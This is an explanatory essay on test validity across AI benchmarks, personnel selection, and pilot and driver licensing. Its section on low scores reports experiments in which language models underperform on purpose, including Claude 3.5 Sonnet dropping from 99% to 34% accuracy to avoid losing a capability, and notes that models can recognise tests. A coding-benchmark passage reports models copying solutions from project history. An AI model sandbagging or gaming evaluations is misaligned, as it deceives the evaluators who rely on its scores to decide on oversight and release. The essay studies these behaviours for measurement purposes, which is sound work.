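A developer can also train a model on thousands of new questions written in the style of a popular benchmark. This is the equivalent of coaching in Texas, and the model may learn something useful from it. A search for copied questions will not detect this training because no item has leaked.

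A fresh parallel test can detect both. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, and checked that people found them about as hard as the old ones. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, by up to about 8 percentage points, while the leading models of the time lost little. Models that could more easily reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests they had memorised some of it.

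A drop on the fresh test may also mean that its questions are harder. One way to separate the two is to include models that cannot have seen the old questions, for example because their developers trained them before the benchmark came out:

contamination effect = (old score − fresh score) for the suspect model − (old score − fresh score) for the clean models.

If the suspect model falls from 90% to 80% and a clean one from 70% to 66%, the fresh test seems to be about 4 points harder and contamination seems to account for the other 6. With 1,000 questions in each test and independent errors, the standard error of that estimate is about 2.6 points, so 6 points is only just distinguishable from zero. Using several clean models makes the estimate more precise. The subtraction is valid only if harder questions lower the scores of weak and strong models by the same number of points, which is doubtful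 when their scores are far apart.

ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s, is a counterexample to the most pessimistic reading of Campbell's law. Researchers had tuned their systems to its public test for years. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs using the original method, and the accuracy of existing systems dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the systems kept nearly the same order, and gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. The team concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder and that the progress was real. This result may not apply to language models, because they may well have trained on test questions, while the image systems of that period did not train on the test photographs.

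### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The answers to SWE-bench Verified were public from the start, because its 500 tasks come from faults that programmers had reported and repaired in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the fault report and the unrepaired code, and must write its own repair. Hidden tests then check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks from an older set and keep the soundest. It abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, explaining the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the tasks.

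OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams, but its tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the task description. For example, the description of a mathematics task covered one fault, but its tests covered three.

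The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, where faulty tasks are naturally more common, and amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score a model could be expected to reach legitimately.

A model can pass some of the faulty tasks if it has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

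To look for more evidence of this kind, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the conversations for leaks. The experiment is convincing evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the material. It doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores, because that would have required a fresh parallel test.

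OpenAI recommended that developers instead use SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks on which it had found fewer signs of contamination. The recommendation lasted less than five months. By July the company had audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken. Besides strict tests and incomplete instructions, they found misleading instructions and tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

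The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score is suspect because it means the model passed about 587 tasks, while the engineers counted only 482 that were not broken. If they were right, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lax tests explain part of this, since the engineers considered them the main problem in about 69 tasks. For the rest, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required, or the engineers may have been too strict in calling tasks broken.

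Some models also had access to the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. This is similar to a student using a crib sheet in an exam. Unlike contamination, it is a problem the test organiser can fix by removing the records.

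OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing models. Material from working projects is realistic, but the people who wrote it were addressing colleagues who knew the background, not trying to write fair examination questions.

### Tests on withheld data, and what secrecy costs

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret, as licensing boards do. On July 27, NIST (2026) announced a voluntary programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Organisations that own unpublished data can submit it with a task. Developers can submit models, which NIST tests in a closed environment meant to keep the data out of anyone's training set.

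NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the programme's first three tests. In one, a model interprets images that physicists use to adjust quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons (641 trials). In another, it checks pictures of variations in human DNA (10,000 trials), and in the third, it looks for emergencies in images from public places (3,000 trials). All three are narrower than a test of general coding ability, but each is close to work that somebody wants done.

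At its launch the programme had results from only one unnamed example model. NIST (2026) hopes to expand in four phases to hundreds of tests and to publish a leaderboard that includes the uncertainty of each score. It has not set dates for the phases. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Keeping data secret protects the step from answers to score, but three tests can't support a general claim about a model.

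Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check the questions. Statistics can flag a suspicious question, but somebody still has to read it. OpenAI could find the faults in the two coding benchmarks only because the tasks, tests and repairs were available to inspect. In 1981 a Florida teenager, Daniel Lowen, showed that the official answer to a geometry question on the Preliminary SAT was wrong, and the testing company had to raise about 240,000 scores. He could prove it because candidates had recently gained access to the questions. Without that access, the error might have stayed in the question bank for years.

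It also matters who can see the secret questions. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in 2024 but left most of it unpublished. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. There was no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check, and competitors didn't have the same access.

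A reasonable compromise is for an independent body to keep the live questions secret, let a few outside experts inspect them in confidence, and publish each set when it is retired. If the body also keeps a public set of similar difficulty, a model that does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones can be identified as having an inflated public score. The Texas papers show that retired questions can still be used for coaching, so new questions have to differ from them in more than the numbers used.

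### When a low score is the better result

All these precautions assume that the test-taker wants a high score, but some people want a low one. A claimant may receive more compensation for a head injury if they do badly on a memory test, and a conscript may hope to fail the army's examination. AI developers now have a similar incentive on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that scores high may face restrictions or a delayed release. A model could also underperform without its developer's knowledge. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

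Psychologists detect deliberate underperformance in people with tests that look harder than they are. In the Test of Memory Malingering, which Tom Tombaugh published in 1996, the patient sees 50 simple drawings. The examiner then shows pairs of drawings and asks which one was in the original set. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5.

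A score far below 25 is therefore suspicious. The probability that a pure guesser gets 17 or fewer right is

P = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,17)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.016,

where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 50. A patient who gets 12 right has almost certainly recognised many of the correct drawings and avoided them. There are innocent explanations to exclude first. Among 1,000 people who really guess, about 16 will score 17 or less, and a patient who misunderstood the instructions may have been pointing at the new drawing each time. With a model, a programming error that swaps the answer labels would have the same effect.

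A score above 17 proves much less. A patient who remembers every drawing can choose to miss 20 of them and score 30, comfortably above chance. Psychologists therefore also use a much higher cutoff, usually 45 out of 50, which most people with real injuries still reach. They set that cutoff by testing many patients who had no reason to pretend, and it produces false alarms among people with dementia. Nobody has a comparable group of AI models known to be weak and to be performing as well as they can.

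The gap is even wider on ordinary benchmarks. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 and scores 16 or less about 2% of the time. A model capable of 90 could aim for any score from 17 upwards without failing the below-chance test. Guessing earns no points on tasks such as writing a program, so a score of zero could reflect either inability or refusal.

Experiments confirm that language models can do this. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could follow an instruction to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on other subjects. Later that year Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave several models multiplication problems and a document saying that a high score would lead to the removal of their mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, although nobody had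 told it to fail. Other research has found that models can often distinguish test material from ordinary use, though less accurately than people in a 2025 comparison. A model that can recognise a test could in principle behave differently during it.

These models are old, and the experiments gave them either an instruction or an obvious motive to underperform. The experiments show that models can underperform on purpose, but they don't measure how often this happens in a normal evaluation. Developers look for signs of it in a model's written reasoning, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

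Training is a stronger check for hidden ability than questioning. The evaluator briefly trains a copy of the model on correct answers to similar questions, then tests it again. A few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult subject, so a large rise in the score suggests that the model already had the ability. In a 2025 exercise led by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared models that hid their abilities and another tried to identify them. Training of this kind was the most promising method, while watching the models' behaviour from outside did not work reliably. But models that hide nothing also improve with training, so the evaluator has to decide how large a rise should count as evidence of hiding. The method also requires access to the model's internal settings, which an outside examiner often doesn't have.

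## Hiring tests and the prediction of job performance

A test score is of little use to an employer unless it predicts how well someone will do the job, even if the score is free of coaching, cheating and deliberate failure. Psychologists have studied how well tests predict job performance for about a century. In the United States, a dispute at a power plant also gave employers a legal reason to care whether their tests do so.

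### The tests at Duke Power

Before 1965 Duke Power employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labour department, where the best-paid man earned less than the worst-paid man in any other department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, took effect on July 2, 1965. That day the company began to require new workers in the better departments to pass two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical understanding, on top of having a high-school diploma. Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued, as Martin recounts in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

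The requirements applied to everyone, but they tended to exclude Black candidates more often than white candidates. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included these two tests. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do good work and win promotions.

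The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the employees in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). The company had not designed its requirements to measure the ability to learn a particular job, and had not shown that they were related to job performance. The Court held that good intentions were no defence, because a neutral-looking test could carry the effects of segregated schooling into the workplace. An employer whose test disproportionately excludes a protected group has to show that the test is related to the job. The rule allows unequal pass rates if the employer can show this, and it also allows a test unrelated to the job if that test excludes no group disproportionately.

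Under a rule of thumb added by federal guidelines in 1978, agencies generally treat a ratio of pass rates below four fifths as evidence of disproportionate exclusion. If 60% of white applicants pass and 30% of Black applicants do, the ratio is 0.5. The Supreme Court made cases over disproportionate exclusion harder for workers to win in 1989, and Congress largely reversed that in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these cases low priority, but an executive order can't repeal the statute.

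### From a list of tasks to a test

In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected a paper company's evidence for its tests, partly because the supervisors who ranked its workers had no stated standard of good work. An employer has to say what a job involves before it can show that a test is related to that job. Employers usually do this through job analysis, which has four steps.

1. An analyst watches and interviews people who do the job, and lists its tasks.
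2. Experienced workers rate how often each task comes up and how much depends on doing it well.
3. The test builder samples tasks according to these weights and turns them into questions or practical exercises.
4. The employer compares people's scores with their later performance, such as output, accidents or supervisors' ratings.

Suppose maintenance electricians rate three tasks from 1 to 5 for frequency and for importance. Checking that a circuit is dead gets 5 and 5, replacing a worn switch gets 5 and 2, and rewiring a distribution board gets 1 and 5. If the analyst multiplies the ratings, the weights are 25, 10 and 5, so a 40-item test has 5 items on distribution boards. If the analyst adds them, the weights are 10, 7 and 6, and distribution boards get about 10 items. The analyst cannot use statistics to settle which method is right. Multiplying gives little weight to rare but dangerous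 tasks, so a careful analyst guarantees them a minimum number of items.

A work sample is a test in which the candidate does part of the job. An employer can defend it partly on the grounds that its content comes from the job. The fourth step still matters, because people who wire a switch perfectly under observation may be careless in their everyday work.

### Following only the people who got the job

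Predictive validity, how well a score forecasts later performance, is usually given as a correlation. But an employer sees only the performance of the people it hired. The same gap weakens the studies of lawyers and doctors. If the employer hired people with high scores, their scores vary less than those of all applicants, which makes the correlation smaller. Psychologists call this range restriction. Similarly, height is a great advantage in basketball but a poor predictor of which professional players score the most points, because nearly all of them are tall.

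The standard correction is

corrected correlation = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among employees and u is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. If the observed correlation is 0.25 and applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as employees' scores, the result is

1.5 × 0.25 / √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25) = 0.375 / 1.038 = 0.36.

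The formula assumes that the employer chose people by their scores on this test, and that the same straight-line relation between scores and performance holds for the people the employer rejected. The employer can't check the second assumption without hiring some of the people it rejected.

Researchers usually also correct for noise in supervisors' ratings. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability to estimate how well the test would predict a perfect measure of performance.

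### The dispute over cognitive tests

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring methods. They put the validity of general cognitive ability tests at 0.51, which made these cheap tests look like one of the best methods available. The average before correction was 0.28, so nearly half of the 0.51 came from corrections. Dividing 0.28 by √0.6, to correct for job performance ratings with a reliability of 0.6, gives 0.36. If applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as employees', correcting for the employees' narrower range then raises it to 0.50.

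Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the range correction had been far too large. Earlier reviewers had estimated range restriction from a small number of studies and applied it to all the others. But most of the studies tested people who already held the job, and their employers had usually chosen them in other ways, such as by interview. If an employer hires the best 10% of applicants at an interview, and interview scores correlate at 0.3 with a cognitive test, the spread of interview scores falls by more than half, but the spread of test scores falls by only about 4%. An observed correlation of 0.25 should then rise to about 0.26, not to 0.36.

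Sackett and colleagues made no range correction where they had no sound evidence about the applicants. Their estimates, compared with the old ones, were:

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
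| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. The two columns draw on partly different sets of studies, so the corrections don't explain every change. Sackett told the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology that he considered this the most important paper of his career, according to SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*

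The practical difference is smaller than one would expect from the argument. An employer that hires at random from the top half of the scores has a 67% chance of getting someone better than the median applicant if the test's validity is 0.51, and a 60% chance if it is 0.31, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves. A lottery would give the employer a 50% chance.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend both the correction and the higher value. People who already hold a job are also a selected group, because many employers require a degree, which indirectly screens for cognitive ability, and poor performers tend to leave or lose their jobs. Other critics object that an average over all jobs hides the fact that cognitive tests predict performance better in complex jobs.

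Sackett and colleagues seem to be right that researchers should not apply a correction from one kind of study to another. But making no correction means assuming no range restriction, which is also unlikely, so 0.31 is probably somewhat too low. For studies from this century alone, the corrected average is about 0.22. After a hundred years of research, the estimate still depends heavily on applicants whose scores nobody recorded.

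The lower estimate matters for the problem in *Griggs*. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* uses the new figures and finds that an employer who already uses other good methods generally loses little accuracy by dropping cognitive tests. Employers have long believed that dropping them would exclude fewer Black applicants but make hiring much less accurate.

### GDPval and the tasks of 44 occupations

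AI developers have begun to build work samples for models, and OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the one closest to a job analysis. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US output. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. They had GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

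A job analyst would use these weights too, but here they determined only which occupations to include. Within each occupation, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks based on their own work. They matched each task to O*NET's list to get broad coverage, but a report that someone writes every week can count for no more than a plan they draw up once a year. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public. A typical task comes with reference files and requires a document, spreadsheet or slide deck that would take a professional about seven hours to produce.

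Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's work with the human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because the models' work has recognisable features, and Grok's sometimes included its name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so many verdicts are open to dispute. When new graders reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings.

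When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work at least as good as the expert's. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). More recent comparisons mostly come from a version run by Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5 on this version, which on the usual rating scale means it should win about 64% of their comparisons. But this version includes no human work, so it can't show how either model compares with a professional.

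A high win rate saves less labour than it seems to, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert needs 404 minutes for an average public task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, or a ninetieth of the expert's time. If the expert accepts 39% of its attempts and redoes the rest from scratch, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

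so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast as before. The calculation also ignores the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, a category defined as work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use.

### The Remote Labor Index and paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) starts from finished jobs instead of a list of occupations. The researchers bought old projects from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, along with the client's instructions, the input files and the delivered work. They discarded more than half and kept 240, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data displays. The projects had taken the freelancers an average of 29 hours each, though half took less than 12. The researchers keep 230 of the projects secret.

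Three graders decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but this is almost no evidence of good judgement because the best system at launch passed only 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree on 0.975² + 0.025² = 95% of it. When graders instead had to say which of two AI attempts was better, or call it a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, modestly above the 33% expected by chance.

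Scores have risen very fast. The 2.5% in October 2025 belonged to an agent called Manus. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), gives the ranking of November 10:

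| Model | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini Argon (Google) | 17.1% |

With 240 projects, the leader's score has a standard error of about 3 points, so its lead is real. Second and third place are one project apart. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, says that the top score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, that is a forecast, and a percentage can't keep doubling; two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

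Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. The 2026 tests gave each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. The new arrangement is arguably fairer, since an employer would want a model to have this help, but the 2025 and 2026 scores aren't directly comparable.

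### How one model can score 71% and 2.5%

In early 2026, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Whether AI appeared able to do office work depended on which benchmark one chose.

GDPval and the index test different kinds of work, which explains much of the gap. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, delivered as text or Microsoft Office files, while the index consists mainly of work that people judge by looking or listening. Language models have been much weaker at the second kind. In the first round, 17.6% of the AI deliverables in the index had corrupted files or similar technical faults, and other deliverables included an 8-second video for a client who wanted 8 minutes.

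Brand and Burnham also cite the longer projects in the index as an explanation, but length now looks like a poor one. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer, as METR assumes in its time horizons. In the index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the time people needed increased. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a musician but hard for a model, and a model can finish hours of a programmer's work in minutes.

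The pass rate also depends on how high the bar is. Suppose the quality of a model's work follows a bell curve and clients accept only work at least two standard deviations above the model's average, which is 2.3% of it. If the average improves by one standard deviation, they accept 16%, and after a further improvement of 0.8, they accept 42%. Steady improvement can therefore produce a sudden jump in the pass rate, and two models that differ modestly in quality can have very different scores. The original model would pass 73% of the time if the bar were 0.6 standard deviations below its average. Quality in animation and in accounting doesn't lie on one curve, but the example shows why neither percentage is the share of a job that a model can do.

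The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader that made a similar error. The Center adjusted the grader until it accepted about 3% of earlier models' work, as the human graders had. The grader then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture from an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the model was crude. The AI grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its scores were useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether to replace a freelancer.

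### What a finished task leaves out

Both tests give the model all the information it needs at the start, which employers rarely do for their staff. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out what the task required. A job analyst would count working that out as part of the job, since finding out what a client wants can take longer than producing it.

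Both tests also leave out work with other people. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, and the index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that involves a client or a team. The model never has to persuade a reluctant accounts department to share its figures, for example. Its responsibility also ends when it hands in the file. An employee who discovers in March that a January forecast used the wrong exchange rate has to tell the people who relied on it and correct it. A test that ends when the forecast is handed in can't measure whether a model would notice the error later, tell those people and fix it.

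Epoch AI ran a test closer to employment by giving six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. One organisation's tasks are a small sample of the world's work, and because every model fell below the standard, the pass rate can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores do better work.

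### Comparing benchmark scores with results at work

The fourth step of job analysis, checking scores against later performance, is largely missing for AI. Studies that correlate many models' benchmark scores with measured results in workplaces appear to be rare. Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to become more useful in practice, but they did not test this. *Work at the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI's study with Upwork, finds shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. These market-wide changes can't show whether models with higher scores do better work in that market.

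In 2024, Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, randomly gave 300 professional translators one of 13 language models, or no model, and paid them for the results. With each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators finished about 12% faster and got better marks. The experiment compares enough models to show a trend, but it relates the translators' performance to computing power instead of a benchmark score. The tasks were also short, and no client relied on the translations.

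A validation study would record the benchmark scores first. Several employers would then assign incoming jobs to models at random, giving each model the same software and budget. Random assignment is essential because a sensible firm gives its hardest jobs to its best model, which may then receive the most complaints. Reviewers who didn't know which model had done a job would record the errors, the hours spent correcting them, and whether the client came back. They would check again some months later.

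The number of models matters more than the number of jobs. Even if the employers measured each model's results perfectly, an observed correlation of 0.5 across 12 models would have a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.83. With 50 models, the interval would be about 0.26 to 0.68, and closely related models would provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

Range restriction would also affect AI benchmarks, though in a different way. Suppose that benchmark scores correlate at 0.9 with results at work across all the models of the past five years, but that the scores of models on sale today vary only a third as much. Applying the usual correction in reverse gives a correlation of about 0.57 among today's models. An employer corrects the figure upwards to learn how well a test works among all applicants, but someone choosing between this month's models needs the lower figure.

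The hardest part would be persuading a firm to use weak models on real customers. The firm could have employees check everything before it goes out, which would protect the customers and still show how much correction each model's work needs. But the employees would then catch many of the mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed for months, which are the most important ones to study.

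## Pilot and driver licences and the measurement of reliability

Nobody can check a landing before it happens, the way a firm can check a new accountant's work before it goes out. Aviation authorities therefore want several kinds of evidence about a pilot, and they keep collecting it for as long as the pilot flies for an airline. Drivers kill far more people than pilots do, yet most pass one short test and never take another.

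### How a pilot earns and keeps a licence

An American who wants to fly a small aeroplane for pleasure has to answer 60 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as weather and airspace, and needs 70% to pass. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also requires at least 40 hours of flight time, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. In the practical test, an examiner questions the candidate on the ground and then watches them fly.

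The FAA publishes how precisely pilot candidates have to fly. In a steep turn, the candidate must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude, 10 knots of the chosen speed and 5 degrees of the required bank. On a short-field landing, the wheels must touch down no more than 200 feet beyond a chosen point, or 100 feet for a commercial licence. A candidate who fails one area fails the test, so good turns can't make up for a bad landing, unlike on the bar examination, where strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. The tolerances also leave examiners less to disagree about, though examiners still have to judge the candidate's decisions, such as whether to turn back from bad weather.

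Logged hours expose a pilot to more conditions than an examiner could fit into one flight, including crosswinds, darkness and busy airports, but nobody grades most of those hours. A pilot also needs a separate rating for each type of jet or large aircraft, because someone who flies a Boeing 737 well may not find the right switch in an Airbus A320. Examiners in medicine found the same case specificity in doctors, and the FAA deals with it by limiting what each rating allows.

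Under the standard federal rules, an airline captain returns to the simulator every six months for a check or a training session, and once a year a check pilot observes an ordinary flight. Many large airlines follow FAA-approved programmes with different intervals. In the simulator, the examiner can make an engine fail just when the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the runway. Most pilots never experience this in a real aircraft, so even 10,000 hours of normal flying gives little evidence of how they would handle it.

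Staged emergencies lose some of their value when pilots know what is coming. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator, sometimes as practised in training and sometimes by surprise. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their reactions to the surprises were slower and more varied. A good result in a predictable check therefore partly reflects rehearsal, like a high score on the Texas school tests.

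### The dispute over 1,500 hours

In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had pulled back on the controls in response to a stall warning, when he should have pushed forward. Congress responded by requiring new airline co-pilots to have the same licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flight time. The rule took effect in 2013. Military pilots need only 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degree programmes need 1,000.

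The Colgan crash was an odd reason for this rule, since both pilots had well over 1,500 hours. The captain had failed several practical tests before passing them on later attempts, and this record was arguably a better warning than his total hours.

Researchers from several American universities have studied whether flight hours predict performance. Their first Pilot Source Study, in 2010, covered 2,156 pilots hired by six regional airlines. Those who had joined with 500 to 1,000 hours did best in airline training. A follow-up found that pilots hired after the new rule needed more extra training than those hired before it. Opponents of the rule often cite these studies, but they have the selection problem that affects most research on hiring. An airline probably hired an applicant with 600 hours only if the applicant was impressive in other ways, and after 2013 a pilot shortage may have made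 airlines less selective. Many of the researchers also worked for universities that train pilots, and the studies measured success in training rather than safety.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, points to the safety record. Between the Colgan crash and January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, accidents on American passenger airlines killed two passengers. But the accident rate had already been falling for decades, and airlines also changed their training and rest rules after Colgan. European airlines hire co-pilots with around 200 hours and also have very few fatal crashes. Fatal accidents are now so rare that comparing crash rates could hardly detect the rule's effect, even if it were large.

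Accidents in small private aircraft are common enough to study. William Knecht's 2015 analysis suggests that a private pilot's risk may stay relatively high well beyond 2,000 hours, so experience seems to matter. But private pilots have no airline training department and usually no co-pilot, so the finding may not apply to airline pilots. Congress kept the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots in 2024.

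### What a driving test takes for granted

The British practical driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and many American ones take about 20. A British candidate fails for one serious fault or more than 15 minor ones. The examiner checks that the candidate can read a number plate from 20 metres away, but not that they can recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, which nearly everyone old enough to drive can do.

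Passing the short driving test is far from proof of competence. Dan Mayhew and colleagues found that the monthly crash rate of new drivers in Nova Scotia fell by about 40% over their first seven months. Many places therefore have graduated licences, which restrict driving at night or with teenage passengers until the driver has had more practice. The state accepts a period of higher risk because people can become experienced drivers only by driving.

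A driving examiner assumes that a human candidate can see well enough to drive and knows how pedestrians behave, but the developer of an automated car has to supply evidence of such abilities. Rules differ in how much evidence they require. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal examiner tests the automated driver. Companies must report crashes, and an order amended in June 2025 gives them five days to report serious ones. California requires permits for testing and for public service, and in 2025 it proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per half a million miles, so a car that crashed as often as the average driver would probably complete 50,000 miles without one.

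Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets the safety standard for automated vehicles at least as high as that of "careful and competent" human drivers, which excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the comparison. The government plans to bring the act fully into force in 2027. The European Union's 2022 rules require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, along with track and road tests, and suggest a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation.

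### Crash rates and their denominators

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has published the most evidence. By the end of September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that they were in 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

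The human data in this comparison are weaker than Waymo's. Waymo must report even minor crashes, while people often don't report theirs to the police. Federal researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo increases the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the 80% reduction would be about 71%. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking.

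Insurance claims avoid part of this problem. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined 25.3 million miles and found two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have been expected to cause about 26. The reduction was still about 90% when compared with drivers of the newest cars. Waymo employees co-wrote both this study and the crash analyses, so a fully independent repeat would help. But an error in one adjustment could not explain differences this large.

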